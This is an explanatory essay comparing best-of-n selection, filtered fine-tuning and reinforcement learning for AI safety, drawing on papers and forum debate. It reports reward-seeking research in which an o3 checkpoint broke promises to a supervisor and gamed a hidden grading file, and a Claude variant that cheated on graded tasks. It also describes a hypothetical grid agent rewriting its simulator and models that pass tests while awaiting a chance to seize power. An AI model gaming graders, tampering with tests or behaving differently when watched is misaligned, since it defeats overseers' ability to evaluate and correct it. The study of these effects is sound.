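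Since the best strength depends on the quality of the score, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how. They compare best-of-n with some better policy that people would like to match. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-n falls short of that policy by at most about

C/n + ε√n.

C measures how rarely the predictor writes what the better policy would write, and ε² is the score's average squared error on the predictor's outputs. The first term shrinks with more draws because a good output is more likely to turn up. The second grows because the error can be concentrated in rare outputs. If all the error is in outputs with a total probability of 1/n, their squared error can be n times the average, and n draws will probably include one of them.

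With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.03 for 10 draws, 0.20 for 100 and 0.33 for 1,000. A shortfall can't exceed 1, so the sum gives no guarantee for 10 draws. Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any large enough n, best-of-n loses roughly as much as the second term in some cases. The best n depends on C and ε, which may be impossible to know in practice for a given prompt.

Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one on a different divergence, chi-squared, which punishes large increases in probability much more severely. The resulting policy multiplies each output's probability by

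max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This factor grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. For the three plans with β = 2, it makes plan C 5.4 times as likely, where the exponential tilt made it 78 times as likely, and the average true value is 1.08 instead of 0.28. (The two penalties are on different scales, so the same β doesn't mean the same strength.) The improvement comes only from avoiding plan C, and the result is still no better than the unselected predictor.

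Because β sets the strength of selection in this method, independently of the number of draws, more draws bring the result closer to the intended policy instead of pushing past it. Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 draws from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on school mathematics. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error. With a good scorer, selecting from thousands of draws can apparently still improve accuracy on problems with a checkable answer.

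Better scorers usually need more data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount supports. In their model, the true values of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Somebody trains a score on M comparisons and then selects with a budget of K nats. Whatever the method, they prove that

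gain in true value ≤ σ√(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)]),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a typical prompt. The first limit holds even for a perfect score, and means that doubling the gain takes four times as many nats. The second holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about the rest.

The recommended budget grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. In the most favourable case, where p = 1, the second limit is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. With 500 times as much data, the budget less than doubles and the ceiling on the gain rises by only 37%.

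Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this pattern well for both best-of-n and exponential tilts. For the smallest proxy, though, a gain proportional to ln M fitted almost as well as one proportional to √(ln M). Aouad and colleagues imitated the tilt by reweighting a fixed set of answers, so the agreement between the two methods doesn't account for other effects of training a model. Their theory also assumes that one answer's quality reveals nothing about another's, which is too pessimistic for a scorer that generalises.

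Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the most general argument that the strength of selection is what matters. They consider an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes. In one example, a program runs the software of a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass.

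People can patch any single loophole in a score, but there are too many to list in advance. Under the assumptions of one model, a safe score would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want, because most good outcomes are unattainable and the score must also rank the alternatives correctly. Random behaviour is safe in this model because causing a catastrophe takes competence.

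They then prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit on how much information a score may contain, however small, selecting with some score within that limit, at some strength, does better than the best uninformed behaviour. The selection is an exponential tilt, so the same reward optimisation algorithm is beneficial here when weak and catastrophic when perfect. The theorem shows only that a suitable score and strength exist, not how to recognise them. With a bad score, even the weakest selection may make things worse, as the tilt at β = 5 did for the three plans.

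### Comparing schemes that are equally useful

A weaker scheme is safer partly because it achieves less. Erik Jenner, another alignment researcher, suggested in the thread under Buck's post that filtering may seem safer than fine-tuning only because people almost never filter hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does.

Matching a fine-tuned model by filtering can take an impractical number of draws. If scores are normally distributed, finding one output three standard deviations above the average takes about 740 draws, and finding one six above takes about a billion. Chan added that reinforcement learning regularly finds sentences more than 30 nats away from the original model. Best-of-n would need about 10 trillion draws to select that strongly, and Chan doubted that the result would clearly be safe either.

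Davidad replied that hard filtering need not sacrifice usefulness, because the answers people approve of most include some that are as useful as any, as well as some that are useless. Jenner wasn't sure, because raters may prefer simple answers that they feel more confident judging, and the simplest convincing answer may tend to be false. Jenner came to think that fine-tuning was somewhat worse, because changing the weights might break useful correlations, but later became less sure of that.

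The three plans show that a filter and a tilt with the same average score may not be equally safe. The filter that keeps plans scoring at least 2 has an average score of 2.08 and an average true value of 1.88. A tilt with a β of about 1.87 reaches the same average score, but its average true value is roughly zero because it gets much of its score from plan C. Gao and colleagues found no such contrast between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, probably because their proxies made few enormous errors. If so, Jenner's suspicion is about right for such scorers and wrong for scorers with errors like plan C's.

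Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers what happens if developers avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Useful behaviour still requires some selection or steering, and without reinforcement learning, developers may need a much smarter model to do the same work. Greenblatt thinks much of the risk grows with how smart the model is. He also thinks the careful conditioning that Hubinger and colleagues propose would need a dramatically smarter model than ordinary reinforcement learning does, if it worked at all.

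In the thread under Buck's post, davidad and Rohin Shah set out a similar argument comparing RLHF with prompting. Suppose a task needs 60 units of ability, RLHF brings out 80% of a model's hidden ability, and prompting brings out 50%. The task then requires a model with 75 units if we use RLHF, or 120 if we use prompting. If models become able to seize power at 100 units, only the RLHF model can do the task safely.

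Davidad was sceptical of several of the premises. Shah's version separates the ability to do the task from the ability to seize power, and assumes that RLHF brings out more of the first but not the second. The argument depends mostly on that assumption. If reinforcement learning also taught the model to plan around obstacles such as human oversight, the 100-unit threshold would be lower for the trained model, and the advantage could disappear.

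Greenblatt expects the type of reinforcement learning to matter more than the amount. He is most worried about training that rewards strategies people can't understand, or that rewards outcomes using a faulty measure that the model learns to exploit. He is much less worried when people read everything the model did and rate it as a whole.

Charlie Steiner suggests keeping selection moderate by conditioning on a score that is high but that people still regularly achieve, rather than seeking the highest possible score. This works much like a quantilizer, because conditioning on a common score can't make any output enormously more likely. For example, about a tenth of the predictor's plans achieve a return of 2, so requesting that return makes no plan much more than ten times as likely.

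Requesting a score that people often reach may have another advantage, because it doesn't suggest to the predictor that the author is an AI. A score that no human ever reaches makes an AI author more plausible, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that a predictor may end up predicting the output of another AI system, possibly a malign one, without its users realising.

Steiner concedes that conditioning gives the model a harder problem, tends to perform worse, and still exploits the raters more as the requested score becomes more extreme. Conditioning is most attractive when good human work is sufficient. If a task needs results that almost nobody in the data achieves, a developer has to either request a rare score or find a predictor for which that score is common. The second option means building the smarter model that Greenblatt warns about.

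## Whether it matters where the pressure is applied

Best-of-n samples several outputs from a predictor and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the predictor's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the weights so that the predictor produces high-scoring outputs without this selection. Some researchers think the difference matters even when both systems earn the same average score, because changing the weights can destroy useful relationships that the predictor learned from its data.

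### Keeping or breaking a correlation

In the thread under Buck's post, davidad gave the argument in four steps:

1. Human feedback is wrong in systematic ways. For example, raters approve of an impressive fabrication more than of "I don't know".
2. In human writing, the features that raters notice tend to occur together with the ones they care about. Text that looks well reasoned is more often coherent and consistent with other information, and a predictor reproduces some of that correlation.
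3. Reinforcement learning pushes the weights towards the features that raters notice, by whatever route works, and this breaks the correlation.
4. Filtering finished outputs keeps the correlation, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the qualities raters thought they were selecting.

A university faces a similar choice if it can either admit the applicant with the best exam mark out of sixty or coach one applicant for the exam. The top scorer probably knows the subject, but the coached applicant may have learned only how to do well on the exam.

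Davidad calls the failure in step 3 causal Goodhart, meaning that a correlation disappears when someone acts directly on the score. In extremal Goodhart, by contrast, the correlation holds for ordinary outputs but not for those with extreme scores. Buck accepted the first two steps and was unsure about the other two.

### A toy model of truth and persuasion

Sam Marks, another participant, worked out an example with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas in which steps 3 and 4 both hold. A language model contains three modules. Module a tries to write things that are both true and persuasive, module b aims only at truth, and module c aims only at persuasion. For each output, every module produces a random number, and these combine as

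truth: T = αa + βb

persuasiveness: P = αa + γc.

The weights α, β and γ determine how much the model relies on each module. None is negative, and they add up to 1. Raters can measure only persuasiveness, so P is the score and T is the true value.

Suppose each of the three weights is 1/3, the modules' numbers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are 1 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. Without selection, the average truth is (1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 and the average persuasiveness is (1 + 2)/3 = 1.

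To find what filtering does, we need the average truth of outputs with a given persuasiveness. For normal distributions this is a straight line, and its slope is the covariance of T and P divided by the variance of P. The two quantities share only the term αa, so their covariance is α²σA², where σA is the standard deviation of a. The variance of P is α²σA² + γ²σC². Therefore

slope = α²σA² / (α²σA² + γ²σC²) = 1 / (1 + (γσC/ασA)²).

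With equal weights and equal spreads, the slope is 1/2, so average truth rises by half a point for each extra point of persuasiveness. Outputs with a persuasiveness of exactly 2 have an average truth of 0.67 + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.17. A filter that keeps everything at 2 or above keeps about one output in 59, and the outputs it keeps have an average truth of 1.25.

Now suppose training can change the three weights but not the modules. The average persuasiveness is α + 2γ, which is highest when γ = 1. The model then relies entirely on module c and reaches an average persuasiveness of 2, but its truth is always zero.

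| Method | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Keeping outputs with P of exactly 2 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Keeping outputs with P of 2 or more | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| Training the weights for persuasiveness | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Marks also pointed out that filtering can become infeasible. If module c averaged 6 instead of 2, training would reach a persuasiveness of 6, but a filter would have to discard about 270 trillion outputs for each one it kept at that level.

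### How much depends on the toy model's limits

Buck replied that the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is the exponential tilt, which need not be worse than best-of-n. The toy model supports this, since with a penalty of 2/9 of a point per nat, the tilt averages 2 for persuasiveness and 1.17 for truth, the same as the outputs that score exactly 2.

This agreement arises because a filter, best-of-n and an exact tilt all multiply an output's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Two outputs with equal scores keep their original relative odds, so the average true value at each score stays as it was in the predictor. These methods change only how often each score comes up. None of them can break the correlation in davidad's sense, although they can all shift probability towards scores where the correlation was already bad, as happens with plan C.

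The gap in the table must therefore come from training that fails to reach the tilt. Paul Christiano attributed this to a limit of the toy model. To match the tilt, module a's average would have to rise from 1 to 2.5 and module c's from 2 to 3.5, with the weights unchanged. But the training in the example can only shift weight between modules, not improve them, so it has to trade off truth against persuasion. Filtering avoids this by drawing many outputs and keeping those that happen to score well. Christiano added that without a KL penalty the comparison depends on the details of gradient descent, though the two methods seemed quite similar in practice.

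Marks agreed that the fixed budget of weights was a doubtful assumption. If each weight could go up to 1 independently, training would set α and γ to 1 and reach a persuasiveness of 3. The average truth would then be 1 + β, which could be anywhere from 1 to 2 because β doesn't affect the reward. Outputs filtered for a persuasiveness of 3 have an average truth of 1.67, so either method could give the higher average truth.

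Even with the budget in place, the result depends on which module is more persuasive. If a averages 2 and c averages 1, training puts all the weight on a, and the average truth is 2. Filtering to the same persuasiveness gives an average truth of 1.5. The toy model shows that training can break a helpful correlation, but if two of its numbers are swapped, training strengthens the correlation instead.

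The toy model also gives an odd result for filtered fine-tuning, which davidad's argument doesn't cover. Suppose we train the model to imitate the outputs that passed the filter, again changing only the weights. The best fit has weights of about 0.61, 0 and 0.39. The examples had an average truth of 1.25, but the trained model's average is 0.61, slightly lower than before training. The model can't produce outputs that are both that true and that persuasive, and it comes closest by not using module b. Careful filtering therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the results will share their good qualities.

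Marks gave the example little weight because it leaves out whatever caused best-of-n to eventually lower the gold score in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. The slope in this toy model is never negative, so harder filtering never lowers the average truth.

Erik Jenner gave a version that doesn't need modules. If two quantities each have an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, picking the pair with the highest first number out of 1,000 gives a first number of about 3.2 and a second of about 1.6. But if the first number's average is raised by 3.2 and nothing else changes, the second still averages 0. Jenner claimed only that changing a model's parameters can destroy a correlation, and he was unsure what changes real training makes. Lawrence Chan, who had pressed him on the point, found nothing to disagree with. Another participant guessed, without much confidence,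 that training would strengthen both the model's tendency to tell the truth and, slightly more, its tendency to please, with no clear difference from conditioning.

Rohin Shah thought conditioning might suffer more from extremal Goodhart than reinforcement learning does, because conditioning can raise the score only by choosing more and more extreme outputs, whereas reinforcement learning can raise it by changing how the model produces them. He doubted, however, that extremal Goodhart is cleanly separable from the other failure.

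Buck's reply also has a gap, because the tilt assigns every possible output its correct reward, while training reveals the rewards of only a sample. A commenter suggested that a model might favour outputs it confidently predicts people will like over others they would like just as much. Nobody in the discussion showed that real models do this.

### Causes, correlations and passengers

Marks thought one lesson still held, namely that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities to the extent that they cause high reward, while filtering selects only for correlation with high reward. This contrast seems too sharp, because reinforcement learning also strengthens abilities that merely correlate with reward.

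One perfect round of reward-weighted regression multiplies each output's probability by its reward divided by the average reward. For any trait that an output may or may not have, it follows that

change in the trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are polite, and polite answers pass a correctness test 60% of the time while the rest pass 45% of the time. The overall pass rate is 48%. After one round of filtering, 0.20 × 0.60 / 0.48 = 25% of the answers are polite. The share rises because polite answers pass more often, even though the test doesn't measure politeness.

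*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern under GRPO. In its simplest experiment, the policy is a table of probabilities. The reward depends on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait is only correlated with that quality. Traits became more common when they were positively correlated with reward and rarer when they were negatively correlated, while the reward function stayed the same.

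The equation also implies that a trait that appears in none of the outputs has no covariance with reward and can't spread this way. But one change to a neural network's weights, unlike a change to one entry in a table, alters many behaviours at once, so training a network on rewarded outputs can introduce traits that never appeared in them. Best-of-n cannot do this.

### How much room the optimiser has

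In the LessWrong discussion about whether less reinforcement learning makes AI safer, porby thought the label "reinforcement learning" was a poor guide and proposed asking instead how much freedom an optimiser has. porby's example was a two-legged robot that has to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. In one version the robot gets a reward only at the summit, and in the other it gets a reward at every step, designed to correct even a misplaced toe.

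Both robots might reach the summit and earn the full reward. The second will walk roughly as its designers intended. The first, if its training ever succeeded, might instead exploit a flaw in the physics simulator that launches it across the map. A reward that specifies only the result can be earned in many ways, few of which the designers have imagined.

Porby added that training with such a distant reward almost never works by itself, because the robot would hardly ever reach the summit by accident and so would have nothing to learn from. Systems that appear to succeed with one rely on another source of structure, such as a powerful world model. Porby's most extreme case was an impossibly fast computer that tries every possible policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n with an enormous n and an untrained predictor. It needs no gradual training of weights, and porby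 considered it far more frightening than any practical reinforcement learning.

On this view, what matters is whether the data, the predictor or the reward rules out most of the strange solutions. Reinforcement learning can leave very little room for them, since a developer can even make its updates identical to those of supervised learning. Learning from a fixed set of recordings generally leaves less room than learning from fresh exploration. Porby also suspected that return conditioning keeps behaviour more varied, because the predictor has to learn what every level of performance looks like, but offered this as an intuition without strong evidence.

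Steven Byrnes objected that a well-structured learner can still surprise its programmers. He gave the example of human civilisation, arguing that nobody could have predicted from the design of the human brain that people would invent nuclear weapons. Porby did not dispute the example, but replied that using a system safely requires understanding the scope of its optimisation, even if its particular strategies are unknown.

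Where the pressure is applied seemed to matter partly because methods differ in how widely they can search. Best-of-10 sampling from a predictor of human writing allows very little search. A single round of filtered fine-tuning allows about as little, but each further round starts from the outputs of the last, so the search can range further each time. A planner that invents its own candidates may search more widely than either, without changing any of the predictor's weights.

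### What training on outcomes leaves in a model

Systems with equal scores could also differ in what they have learned to pursue. If a coin is always on the right, a robot that earned its reward by running to the right may have learned "get the coin" or "run right", and nobody can tell which. Similarly, a language model may do what its developers intended, or it may do whatever it expects its grader (the process that scores its outputs) to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended.

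In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured this by changing those beliefs and observing the behaviour. To change the beliefs, they fine-tuned the model on invented documents, written like news articles or textbooks, that present the grader's preferences as facts. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

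They trained two copies of each model. One copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents described the reverse. A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the other party prefers them.

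The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always obeyed the grader and −100 for one that always obeyed the other party. The other party is needed because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users also want comprehensions, and write them to be helpful.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three matters of coding style, the grader gap trended upwards. Gaps between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. These other gaps are a useful control, because they should have grown too if the model had simply absorbed the documents better at later stages.

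They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the opposite.

| Stage of the run | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
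|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on who it believed was rewarding it. With the right belief about its grader, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so it might have passed an ordinary honesty test. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap in honesty between these beliefs also grew.

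These results come from one training run at one company, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. In an independent replication attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and found no such effect. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference, but this kind of reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

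The variety of training tasks plausibly matters. A local habit earns reward only in one kind of task, whereas reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, can earn reward in all of them. Suppose each success doubles the odds of the strategy behind it, and training consists of 20 successes. If they all come from one kind of task, the odds of a local habit and of reward-seeking can both double 20 times. If they come from 20 different kinds, the odds of each local habit double once while those of reward-seeking can still double 20 times, which would multiply its odds relative to any one habit by more than 500,000.

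A forum essay, *Physics of RL*, makes this argument with a more careful toy model. It argues that reward-seeking can come to dominate however rare it is at the start, if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would give researchers a shared way to test arguments about how traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative.

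The same reasoning applies to filtered fine-tuning on a wide range of tasks, because it also strengthens whatever produced the successes. It doesn't apply to best-of-n, where the weights stay the same and past success doesn't strengthen any strategy.

According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected, and patterns that were more likely to begin with have an advantage. When an honest pattern and a reward-seeking one earn the same reward, which one training selects depends on the starting model and on how the training is set up.

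### Supervised training can leave similar things behind

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce reward-seekers, which makes the safety gain from avoiding reinforcement learning less clear. To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues used supervised training alone to make three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one that favoured the user, one that favoured the grader and one that favoured OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version showed a large gap in favour of the party it had learned to please. The researchers chose the training examples to instil these preferences, so the experiment shows that imitation can teach a model to favour its grader, but not that ordinary filtering would do so by accident.

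Supervised training does have large accidental effects in other cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who fine-tuned a well-behaved model on examples of insecure code. The model became malicious in general, suggesting that a bored user try random expired medicines and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Training a model to use 19th-century names for birds made it express 19th-century opinions about women. Neither experiment involved a reward, and the side effects were much stranger than politeness.

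The same essay describes a contrasting result from Anthropic. Qi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which it could pass only by cheating. The model cheated often and inventively on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers added a prompt announcing a grade and put a visible grader in its environment.

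In these two cases, supervised training caused the more general misbehaviour. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer, since the models, tasks and years all differ. The two problems also call for different precautions. A model that is malicious everywhere is easy to catch, while one whose behaviour depends on whether a grader is present might pass a safety evaluation that appears to it to reward good behaviour.

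What the training rewards also matters. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic conversations. According to the technology news site The Decoder, these conversations made up only a small share of the training, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on tests for deception and reward hacking. A reward-seeker might do well on such tests too, so the result would be more convincing alongside a measurement of the grader gap.

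It would be easier to settle how much the place of selection matters if a study matched run-time selection, filtered training and reinforcement learning at equal scores, then tested what each system does when nobody is scoring it. The following studies don't do this. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores, but only for the quality of the answers. Samineni and colleagues compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO on accuracy. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained models on a card game, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. Prolonged supervised training cut one model's accuracy under changed rules from 17.5% to 9.0%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 15.4%.

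Such a test would apply all three methods to the same predictor, adjust them until their average scores were equal, and then measure the grader gap in each resulting model. Best-of-n could not change the predictor's own gap, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The result for filtered fine-tuning would be the most interesting. The link between weighted imitation and reinforcement learning suggests that many rounds of fine-tuning on a model's own successes would leave much the same traits as GRPO, while a single round might leave few.

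Switching off the scorer in a best-of-n system immediately restores the original predictor, but a trained model keeps whatever it has learned after the grader is removed, including any tendency to predict what a grader would score highly. This difference follows from how the two methods work, so it needs no experiment to confirm.

Where the pressure is applied may also affect how easy a model is to inspect, as an example from a related forum discussion suggests. Suppose developers train a model with a reward based on a probe, a small program that checks the model's internal activity for signs of truthfulness. They then train a second model to imitate the first one's outputs perfectly. The first model may have learned to produce the internal activity that the probe rewards without becoming more truthful. The second model was never rewarded for this, so its internal activity might be easier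 to interpret. Its outputs are no safer to act on, though, because they are the same as the first model's.

### Where the score comes from

Some failures don't depend on the scheme at all, because they come from the score. Suppose a predictor answers a hard question with "I don't know" 70% of the time, a fabrication 20% of the time and the correct answer 10% of the time. Hurried raters approve of 30% of the "I don't know" answers, 80% of the fabrications and 90% of the correct answers. Among the approved answers, the share of fabrications is

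0.20 × 0.80 / (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.16 / 0.46 = 35%.

Filtering for approval, one perfect round of filtered fine-tuning, and asking a return-conditioned predictor for an approved answer all produce this result. Correct answers also rise from 10% to 20%, which could make the method look successful. Checking the answers would remove the fabrications under any of the three methods, but switching from one method to another would not.

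Scores come from three main sources, each with its own typical errors. Scores based on human approval favour whatever convinces people. Buck distinguishes between raters who don't know whether an output is good, whose feedback fails to favour good outputs, and raters who are actively wrong, whose feedback favours deceiving them. Quick approval can also differ from considered judgement, which was davidad's objection to the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

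A learned forecast, such as a reward model's score or a world model's prediction, has errors of its own in addition to those in its training data. Selection favours outputs whose forecasts are too high, as with the planner that walked to the wrong side of a wall. Developers can correct these errors by trying some of the selected outputs and retraining the forecaster on the results, if the trials are safe.

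Scoring outputs by their observed results avoids forecasting errors, but each output has to act before it can be scored, and the measurement can still be faulty. A program may pass its tests because it works or because it interferes with them. Højmark and colleagues show an o3 checkpoint adding an irrelevant piece of code because a grading file hidden in its workspace checked for it. Best-of-n would choose the same program if the predictor happened to write it. But training makes the trick more common each time it succeeds, so the same faulty test does more damage over many rounds.

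Davidad suggested keeping some separation between what the system optimises and the judgement people use to decide whether they like the result, much as an analyst tests a financial model on data that wasn't used to fit it. The system might pursue precisely stated goals inside a simulation, and people would choose better goals if they disliked what happened. Robert Kirk, another participant, replied that people who keep changing the goals until the results look good are still selecting for results that look good, though more weakly. He also doubted that anyone could state goals precisely enough to cover most of what people care about.

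Roger Dearnaley proposed applying the score to human writing or to a weaker model's outputs, and training the stronger model on the result. A very capable model then has no chance to persuade the raters, because they never read its outputs during training. But the feedback is less concentrated on what the stronger model does, so training probably needs more of it. The raters' mistakes about human writing would remain.

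Even a model with a perfect score might behave well under every test while waiting for an opportunity to seize power, a danger Buck lists separately. Another commenter observed that this problem isn't specific to human feedback and can arise in any reinforcement learning that rewards only outputs. It can also arise in filtered fine-tuning. Best-of-n can't give such a plan to a predictor that lacks one, but if the predictor already has one, choosing its best outputs won't reveal it.
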